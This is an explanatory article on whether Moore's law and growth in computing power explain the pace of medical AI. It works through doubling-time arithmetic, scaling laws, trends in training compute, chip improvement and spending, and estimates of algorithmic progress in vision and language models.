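# Do Moore's law and computing power explain the pace of medical AI?

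## The claim made in medicine, and the quantities it mixes

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise needs a clinician's judgment, such as reading a photograph of the retina, predicting which intensive-care patient will get worse or answering a question about a drug. Early systems followed rules that programmers wrote one at a time, while current systems learn from examples. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the discussion has been about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Doctors and commentators often say that this technology doubles in power every year or two. Many of them cite Moore's law, an observation about computer chips, sometimes as the cause of this pace and sometimes as a slower pace that AI has exceeded.

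Robert Pearl, a plastic surgeon who once ran The Permanente Medical Group, the largest physician group in the United States, has quantified the claim. In March 2023, on the physicians' commentary site KevinMD, he asked readers to assume that the power and speed of generative AI would follow Moore's law, which he described as a doubling of "computational progress" roughly every two years. On that assumption, ChatGPT's power would grow 32-fold in ten years and more than 1,000-fold in twenty. In April 2024, in Axios' *A doctor's bullish case for AI, co-written by AI*, he granted that the existing tools were not ready for patients but said the technology was "doubling in ability every year". In May, in *Nvidia's AI Bot Outperforms Nurses*, Pearl (2024) concluded that the technology's power would grow 32-fold in five years and more than 1,000-fold in ten.

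The arithmetic is correct. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time, and after *n* doublings it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *n*. Ten years at two years per doubling makes five doublings, or growth by a factor of 32. At one year per doubling, the same growth takes five years. Over a fixed period, the change in rate matters far more than it seems to, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor.

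| Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |

In these pieces, Pearl cites no measurement made between March 2023 and April 2024 that would justify moving from the upper row to the lower one. In the 2023 essay, he presents the rate as an assumption, beginning the passage with "Let's assume". In the 2024 article, he attributes the yearly doubling to unnamed "experts", and he gives no figure to support his remark to Axios. In an undated post about a panel at Stanford, he writes that generative AI "is projected to be 32 times more powerful" in five years, also without a source. The faster rate may be older than the interview, because Pearl also wrote in *chatgpt physicians friend or foe* that the tools would become 30 times more potent in five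 years, and the biographical note under that post still lists an earlier book as his newest. He later described the doubling as something that had already happened. According to the episode summary of *How GenAI, telemedicine and AI assistants will reshape medicine*, from Fixing Healthcare, a podcast he co-hosts, he now holds that generative AI has at least doubled in power annually since ChatGPT came out, but the summary doesn't name a test that showed this.

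Pearl also changes what he says is growing. In the KevinMD essay, ChatGPT becomes 32 times "more powerful", and some paragraphs later the same 32 applies to "the computing power". By 2024, the thing that doubles is "ability". Pearl often compares the growth to trading a bicycle for a car and then a rocket. A bicycle's speed can be measured, so anyone can check the multiplication: 32 times a cyclist's 15 miles an hour is 480, which is closer to the speed of an airliner than a car. Pearl was writing for a general audience, and it was fair to tell them that the tools of 2023 were a poor guide to later ones, but a claim about a rate of doubling needs a measurable quantity, and he gives no unit for the power of ChatGPT.

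### Moore's law in the medical literature

*Artificial Intelligence in the Intensive Care Unit* (Gutierrez, 2020), a review for critical-care doctors, also links Moore's law to AI, as Pearl does. In its account, transistors double every two years, and as a "corollary" so does the speed of computation. Powerful processors made personal computers common, which helped make the internet possible, and the internet spread free software and spurred computer scientists to write algorithms that imitate human intelligence. The accompanying chart plots a different quantity, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, starting with a mechanical machine of the early 1900s. Moore's law cannot explain the first half of that curve because transistors did not yet exist.

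An article on eye care, *Technology and Innovation in Global Ophthalmology*, likewise lists Moore's law among the advances behind new methods, along with cloud computing, the growing stock of health data and a separate revolution in AI methods. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Health Care Applications*, a medical viewpoint article, credits a combination of much more computing power, an even larger increase in data and better training algorithms, but doesn't mention Moore's law.

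Definitions of Moore's law vary between texts. Gutierrez describes it as a doubling of transistors every two years. In *Back to the future*, an essay comparing AI with nuclear energy, Dinov (2025) defines it as a doubling of computing power about every 18 months. *Academic publisher guidelines on AI usage*, which is not a medical paper, states that processing power doubles every six months, faster than Moore's law.

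Industry executives say AI is improving faster than Moore's law. In Healthcare IT News' *AI, machine learning will shatter Moore's Law in rapid-fire pace of innovation*, Dale Sanders of the health-data company Health Catalyst puts the rate of improvement in machine learning "way beyond what Moore's Law is to chips", and a marketing director at the chipmaker Intel agrees. Neither offers a measurement for machine learning. The article does give prices for gene sequencing, which readers can check. Sequencing James Watson's genome cost $2 million in 2007, and the price of sequencing a genome had since fallen to $1,000, a 2,000-fold drop, or about eleven halvings.

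### Four quantities under one word

Such claims mix four things: the number of transistors on a chip, the computation used to train a model, the efficiency of the training method, and what the finished model can do. These have different units and grow at different rates.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year, and a decade later he lengthened the period to two years. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) examined product data from 1959 to 2013 from Intel and from Fairchild, where Moore had worked before. It found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months after that. Some of the increase came from larger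 chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years. The number of transistors per square millimetre, which is the better measure of miniaturization, doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months later. This growth was uneven. Density rose at least tenfold in about six years, then hardly changed for three years or more, and then rose again.

*Neuromorphic engineering*, an article on brain-like chips, lists 2,300 transistors on an early microprocessor and 200 billion on a modern graphics processor (the type of chip that does most AI work). That is about 26 doublings. At two years each, they would take 52 years, which is roughly the time since the first microprocessors went on sale in the early 1970s.

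People associate Moore's law with speed because smaller transistors switch faster and waste less energy, so for a long time a chip with more of them was also a faster chip. But the law is a loose shorthand for computing power. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*, a medical article on robots and devices at the point of care, compares small AI computers that sold for about $250 in 2015 and in early 2025. The 2015 computer performed 1 trillion operations per second and moved 25.6 gigabytes of data per second in and out of memory. The 2025 computer performed 67 trillion operations per second and moved 102 gigabytes, on the same 15 watts. Doubling every two years would give a 32-fold increase over ten years. Operations per second grew 67-fold, about twice that, while memory traffic grew only fourfold. This is only one pair of products, but it shows that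 "computing power" may double every 20 months or every five years, depending on whether one measures operations or memory traffic.

Training compute, a separate quantity, is the computation used to train an AI model. A model is in essence a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means repeatedly running examples through the formula, comparing the output with the right answer, and shifting the weights a little to bring the next output closer. *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* describes a system that learned in this way to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Its developers gave it a very large set of retinal images labelled with the diagnosis, rather than programming it to look for particular lines or edges. To find out whether a model has learned anything general, developers keep part of the data out of training,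 commonly 20 or 30 percent according to Gutierrez, and test the model on those cases. Training a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT begins with the same weight adjustments on text, where the right answer is the next word.

Every one of these adjustments consists of additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A company can therefore double its training compute without any help from Moore's law by running the same chips for twice as long or buying twice as many. According to *The AI gambit*, an article on AI and climate change, the computing behind AI doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in step with Moore's law. After the arrival of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the compute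 that AI developers used grew faster than improvements in chips alone could supply.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that one year's best method needs 900 units of training compute to reach a certain test score, and that a year later researchers find a method that needs 300. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled, even if the chips have not changed. The usual measurements include the effect of better data as well as better code, since well-chosen training text also reduces the compute needed.

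Doctors care about what a model can do, which is measured in the units of whatever test is used. The retinopathy system had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, meaning it caught 87 of every 100 diseased cases and correctly cleared 98 of every 100 healthy ones. Gutierrez reports on a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that learned from the records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. Its specificity was also 98 percent, but its sensitivity was 26 percent, so it missed about three in four cases, and Gutierrez judges its usefulness severely limited. There are therefore at least two measures of how "powerful" the program is, and neither follows from the size of the computer. It is also unclear what doubling would mean for a percentage that cannot exceed 100.

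### How the rates combine

Researchers who study AI progress do multiply two of these quantities. Effective compute is training compute times algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to 1 for some reference year or method:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a developer uses the same amount of compute as last year but a method three times as efficient, effective compute has tripled, because last year's method would have needed three times the compute to get the same result.

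When two quantities multiply, their growth rates combine by a simple rule. If compute doubles every T1 months and efficiency every T2 months, then after *t* months compute has gone through *t*/T1 doublings and efficiency through *t*/T2. The product has gone through the sum of the two, so its own doubling time T satisfies

1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2

The rule can be checked against Burg and Ausubel's chip data. The number of transistors on a chip equals the number per square millimetre times the area. In the later phase, density doubled every 33 months and area doubled every 8.3 years, or about 100 months. The rule gives 1/33 + 1/100, or about 1/25, so the transistor count should double about every 25 months, which is the doubling time they found.

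For AI, this section assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These are round figures for large language models, and the evidence for them comes later. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the number of doublings in a year. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings, so compute doubles every 5.2 months. Threefold growth is 1.58 doublings, so efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows 15-fold a year. That is 3.9 doublings, or one about every 3.1 months. Moore's law, at two years per doubling, amounts to growth of 41 percent a year.

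On these figures, Pearl's yearly doubling is too slow for training compute and for efficiency, and much too slow for the two combined. The faster rates don't prove him right, because they measure what goes into a model rather than its ability. Growth of fifteen times a year for five years is a factor of about 760,000, but that doesn't mean a program for spotting sepsis becomes 760,000 times better at it. More effective compute usually improves performance, but only testing a model on a particular medical task can show how much better it has become at that task.

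Four explanations of the pace of medical AI differ in what they treat as its main cause. In the computing-power explanation, models improve mainly because developers train them with more compute, through higher spending as well as better chips. In the software explanation, better methods and data contribute as much or more, by reducing the compute needed for a given result. In the explanation from medicine's own limits, the pace depends on clinical trials, patient data, regulation and physical work. This fits the finding in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* that AI generally speeds up cognitive research tasks more than physical ones. In the self-acceleration explanation, AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so each generation helps bring about the next one sooner.

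## The case that computing power drives progress

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known argument for computing power in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He argued that most researchers work as if the computing power they have will stay the same. That is nearly true during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what human experts know. But over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a simple method that can use more of it overtakes the program built on expert knowledge.

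Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. He says most computer chess researchers were dismayed, because they had spent their time on methods that used human understanding of the game. Developers of medical AI made a similar change when they stopped writing rules and began training systems on labelled images, as with the retinal system described above.

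Sutton names Moore's law as the ultimate reason, "or rather its generalization of continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". The correction matters because the cost of computation can fall for reasons other than the number of transistors. The essay interprets history and gives no rates, so it can't be used to work out how much better a model would become with ten times the compute. Researchers use scaling laws for that.

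### A scaling law, term by term

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of language models, the smallest with 768 adjustable weights and the largest with 1.5 billion. They varied the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and took it from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their law for compute is:

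L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, which measures the model's error. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

C is the training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion a second. C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop-days, whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.050, determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases. The law assumes the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for each compute budget.

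At 0.01 petaflop-days of compute, the formula gives a loss of 3.35, which means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 3.5 percent. At 10 petaflop-days, a thousand times as much, the loss falls to 2.37 and the typical probability rises to 9.4 percent.

Developers can estimate training compute, C, before training a model. For each token, each weight takes about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction, so C is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop-days.

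The evidence for computing power is how regularly a model's loss falls as computing power increases. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the design of the model hardly mattered in comparison. When they changed a network's proportions by a factor of 40 but kept its size the same, the loss changed by only a few percent. They also tested the models on books and Wikipedia articles, where the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell along with the loss on the training text. This is one reason to expect a general model to get better at medical text even if nobody trained it for medicine, although their test sets included no collection of clinical notes.

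The exponent is also very small, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4 percent. Halving the loss requires 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute, which would take more than eight years at fivefold growth a year. At that pace, this measure improves dependably by about 8 percent a year, far less than a yearly doubling. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do, but the law covers only the prediction of text.

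Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later researchers therefore added a constant. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) lists Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) among those who did so and says that it improved the fit. Their version has two inputs, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

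L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model is, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the second term as the error from approximating language with a network of only N weights, and the third as the error from stopping training after a limited amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments.

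This formula shows how a developer can waste compute. More text barely helps if the model is too small, because the second term dominates, and extra weights barely help if there is too little text. The formula also rules out extending the curve indefinitely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local fits whose slope can differ between regimes.

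### How fast training compute has grown

The first widely cited estimate came from OpenAI in 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. A 2019 addendum added ten papers from before 2012 and put the doubling time in that earlier period at about two years.

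Stanford University's AI Index report for 2019 repeated both rates and added that AI results had closely tracked Moore's law before 2012. Computer Weekly then reported that the speed of AI was outpacing Moore's law. A reader would take that to mean that the programs were improving at OpenAI's rate, but OpenAI had measured only the computation used to train them. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a year of growth in computation at that rate lowers the loss by less than 12 percent.

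The rate was probably too high as well. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 (an estimated range of 17 to 29) and every 6 months or slightly less from 2010 on (an estimated range of 4 to 9).

They also found a separate group of very large models, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. These used roughly 100 times as much compute as ordinary systems of the time, and their compute doubled about every 10 months. In their view, this explains why earlier estimates of growth disagreed. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a single trend to a small sample that started with ordinary systems and ended with very large ones, so they overestimated the growth rate. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, compared only very large models and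 concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is thin. The trend includes only 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they first picked them by intuition and justified the cut-off afterwards. The break around 2010 is much clearer. Until then, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, so better chips roughly accounted for the growth.

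The standard source for current models is Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI systems. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The total increase over that period is about 10,000-fold. The largest known training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies often don't disclose such figures, so some of the data points are estimates.

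Only part of medical AI benefits from this growth in computing power. A chatbot that a company builds on a frontier model does, but a university hospital's own program for reading scans doesn't, unless the hospital can pay for the same machines to train it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the speed of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, compared with 1.9-fold for government and university systems. Companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from about 40 percent to about 80 percent.

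### How much of the growth is Moore's law

Better chips account for less than half of the fivefold growth. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has risen 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, which is slightly slower than Moore's law. (A 16-bit number is stored as 16 binary digits. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise.)

If training compute grows by a factor of 5 and chip speed by a factor of 1.36, everything else must supply the rest:

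5 / 1.36 ≈ 3.7

Chip speed accounts for about a fifth of the growth. The rest comes from more chips, longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated with logarithms, and the logarithm of 1.36 divided by the logarithm of 5 is 0.19. If chip speed grew 41 percent a year, as in the textbook version of Moore's law, instead of 36 percent, its share would rise only to 22 percent.

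Pilz and colleagues report that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year, and that the longest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying these by the 1.36-fold yearly gain in chip speed gives about 3, which leaves a further factor of about 1.6 to explain. Part of that probably comes from faster number formats, and part from frontier developers buying the best chips on the market rather than average ones. This reconstruction is rough because the sources cover different years and different sets of machines.

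The share attributed to chips depends on which chips are measured. In the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, partly because owners replaced old chips with the newest generation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) examined data-centre processors from Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, from the mid-2000s to 2025. The 16-bit speed of these processors doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.62-fold a year. Either growth rate raises the share attributed to chips to about 30 percent.

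Performance per dollar matters more to buyers than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what customers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The calculation uses the chips' specified speeds, which real training runs don't reach.

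| Measure of chip improvement | Growth a year | Factor left for everything else | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, AI chips in general | 1.36 | 3.7 | 19% |
| Performance per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 3.4 | 25% |
| Speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 | 3.1 | 29% |
| 16-bit speed, Nvidia data-centre chips | 1.62 | 3.1 | 30% |

Number formats complicate all of these rows. The H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs 67 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 130 trillion in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Its tensor cores, circuits that only multiply tables of numbers, reach 990 trillion in 16 bits, which is 15 times the 32-bit rate on the same chip with the same number of transistors. Measures of training compute count every operation as one FLOP, whatever its precision, so a developer who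 moves from 32 to 16 bits, or from 16 to 8, appears to have gained computing power.

Some measures leave this gain out. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit arithmetic and warns that performance in actual AI training may be higher. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent weights each operation by its number of bits, so doubling the number of operations at half the precision counts as no improvement. Including the switch to new formats would give chips a larger share than the table shows. But much of that extra share came from engineers redesigning chips for AI, and miniaturization alone would not have produced it.

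### Spending as the larger driver

Developers have increased their compute mostly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year. This agrees well with the price data, since 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times as much compute. On these figures, spending accounts for just over three quarters of the growth in compute.

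Pilz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. Their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, and their power demand doubled each year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine that had about 28,000 AI chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts of power. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households use. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a missing machine or two could shift the trends.

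Spending has since grown much larger. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. These sums include the cost of experiments and of answering customers' questions, not just training.

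A sound objection to this way of dividing the credit is that it gives chips too little. Cheaper computation makes more uses of AI worth paying for, so it may be a cause of the spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a case of the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once it becomes cheaper. If performance per dollar had not improved for three years, Anthropic's current budget would buy less than a third of the compute, and Anthropic might not have found investors for a budget of that size. No split in logarithms can answer this objection, because such a split adds up contributions and doesn't show what would have happened without one of them.

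But chips improved at a similar pace for decades before 2010 without such a surge in investment. Pilz and colleagues describe a different loop, in which investment paid for larger systems, these produced more capable models, and the models attracted users and further investment. In their account, the turning point came when companies began to train models they could sell, such as GPT-3. Moore's law was therefore a steady background condition, while the change in the pace of AI since 2010 came mostly from how much companies were willing to spend.

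### What could slow the growth

Spending can grow much faster than chips improve, but its growth can also stop sooner. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends of 2019 to 2025 continue, the leading system of June 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. They consider the chips and the money attainable. The power is harder to secure, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no industrial site uses anything close to it.

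Developers can partly get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They can also sign contracts for power far in advance. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon to train and run its models.

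Electricity supply has not so far kept the largest sites from exceeding projections. Pilz and colleagues projected a system equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips for June 2026. Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1.5 million, though the two sources define equivalence somewhat differently. The dashboard also indicates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have to decide in 2026 how much compute to have in 2028.

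Memory is a second constraint, and Moore's law does little to relieve it. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data quickly enough to avoid delays. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this memory, together with the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Processors, where the transistor count matters most, were not the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent. The study of Nvidia's chips found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit computing speed.

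The third constraint is money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the companies with the largest cloud data centres would make capital investments of $770 billion this year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The same month, Epoch AI calculated that by the third quarter Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would invest more than the cash their operations generated, so further growth would depend on borrowing or other outside funds. In August it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's plans. These findings are compatible, because lenders may well cover the gap for some years while sales are growing quickly.

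The largest training runs probably cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so the largest runs would take up twice as large a share of new chips every year. There is still room for this, since Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. But that margin allows only a little over three doublings. Making runs longer would also help only a little. At the recent rate of lengthening, the largest would take 16 months in 2030, and a model that took so long to train could be out of date on release.

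Predictions that growth in computing power would soon end have a poor record. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser projected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time forward, found that the resulting costs would be unsustainable, and suggested that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that growth could not continue at that rate, but computing power kept doubling about every five months for at least another four years.

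### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, does not fit the computing-power explanation well. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, yet Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model. If the estimate is right, the company trained its best model with less compute even though it had more money and chips than ever.

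Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it divided compute between two stages of training. A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training), which traditionally takes nearly all of the compute. Developers then train it further on tasks (post-training). From late 2024, OpenAI used post-training to teach models to reason through a problem at length before answering, and found that adding compute there improved them more than adding the same amount to pre-training. Post-training had used little compute until then, so it could grow many times over on a model of moderate size without making the total large. Doing the same on a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken more compute and more time, while competitors were releasing their own reasoning models.

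On this account, the dip in training compute was temporary. Once post-training uses about as much compute as pre-training, developers can't expand it much further without a large increase in the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the long-run trend, but it implies that progress from one model to the next doesn't always follow total training compute. OpenAI got a better model from a smaller run because its researchers had improved their methods and used the chips more productively.

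## The case that software improves faster than hardware

Better software was speeding up computing long before anyone trained a chatbot. The clearest evidence comes from running new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware, which suggests that two decades of better programming improved performance about as much as two decades of better chips.

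Many other kinds of software have hardly improved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a survey of 57 textbooks and over 1,100 research papers that found little or no progress in around half of all families of algorithms.

Researchers cannot calculate from theory how much computation a neural network needs to learn a task, so they estimate algorithmic progress from trained models. Their estimates of how long it takes for the required compute to halve range from two months to 16 months, partly because researchers hold different things fixed.

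### Image recognition

In a 2020 OpenAI paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012 at naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 15 popular networks from public code, with few adjustments. Seven years after AlexNet, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute to match its performance, which means the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months.

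Hernandez and Brown add that Moore's law would have given an 11-fold cost improvement over the same period. A reader could take this to mean that chips supplied 11 of the 44 and software only the remaining factor of four. But the 44 counts operations, and a network that needs fewer operations needs fewer of them on any chip. The 11 is about the price of each operation. By "Moore's law", Hernandez and Brown mean that the price of a FLOP halves every two years, which makes three and a half halvings in seven years, or a factor of 2^3.5 ≈ 11. The two savings multiply:

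cost of training = number of operations × price per operation

Together they cut the cost of training by a factor of about 480 (44 × 11), so a training run that cost $1,000 in 2012 would cost about $2 seven years later. The 44 was measured, but the 11 comes from a rule of thumb, and Hernandez and Brown mention that the price trend had recently slowed.

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, fell at a similar rate, halving every 17 months. Progress was faster over shorter periods in other fields. In translation from English to French, a new design matched one from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. In the game of Go, AlphaZero needed an estimated eight times less compute than its predecessor from a year earlier. They warn that they had few data points on few tasks. Their method also measures progress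 only after a capability exists, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible.

Erdil and Besiroglu object to using a single threshold. An early network can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, in which case better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. They calculate that the OpenAI rate could vary about tenfold depending on the threshold.

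To avoid it, they fitted one curve to the published results of more than 100 vision networks, with terms for compute, for the number of training images and for the calendar year. The part of the curve that deals with compute is:

C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

C is effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each year adds 0.159 to C. A developer still using the previous year's methods could match that gain only by raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means using 2.8 times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report a central estimate of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. They describe the central estimate as more than twice the pace of Moore's law, but the slow end of the interval would be no faster.

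The researchers also divided the credit for the fall in error rates between compute and better methods. The split depends on which is assumed to change first, so they averaged over every possible order, using a technique called Shapley values. Better methods accounted for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to one later network and 44 percent of the improvement to a much larger one. They concluded that methods had been about as important as compute.

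These two studies are the closest to medical imaging, because programs that read retinal photographs use the same kinds of network. The yearly term for data in Erdil and Besiroglu's curve was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so newer methods saved computation without clearly reducing the number of images a network had to see. This limits what hospitals can expect from the progress, because a hospital with only a few thousand labelled scans is usually short of images rather than computing power.

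### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues, who include Erdil and Besiroglu, applied the same idea to text. They gathered data on over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 research papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis required each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and score on at least one of three standard collections of text, and about 230 models had all of these. Those models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest used more than 100 million times the compute of the smallest.

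Their starting point was the scaling law with two inputs, the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. They added time by assuming that better methods make a model behave as if it had more weights and more text than it really has:

effective N = N × e^(g₁ × years)

effective D = D × e^(g₂ × years)

Here g₁ and g₂ are yearly growth rates estimated by the fit, and years are counted from a fixed reference date. Ho and colleagues put the effective values into the scaling law in place of N and D. They left out the constant for unavoidable error because they could not estimate it reliably from their data and it made no practical difference to the result. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add, and the required compute halves every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years. A sum of 0.99 a year gives a halving time of 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

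They reached this central estimate after comparing around 90 variants of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The chosen variant explained about 91 percent of the variation in those models. Pooling the ten best variants gave 7.8 months, so the central value depends little on the exact formula.

The uncertainty is much larger in the version of the paper that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, than in the first version. The central value is still about 8 months, but the interval went from about 5 to 14 months at 95 percent confidence to around 2 to 22 months at 90 percent. A 95 percent interval for the published version would be wider still, so the uncertainty grew by even more than these figures suggest. Anson Ho, the first author, explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the wider interval comes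 from updated data. He also mentions a bug in the original code, which hardly changed the numbers.

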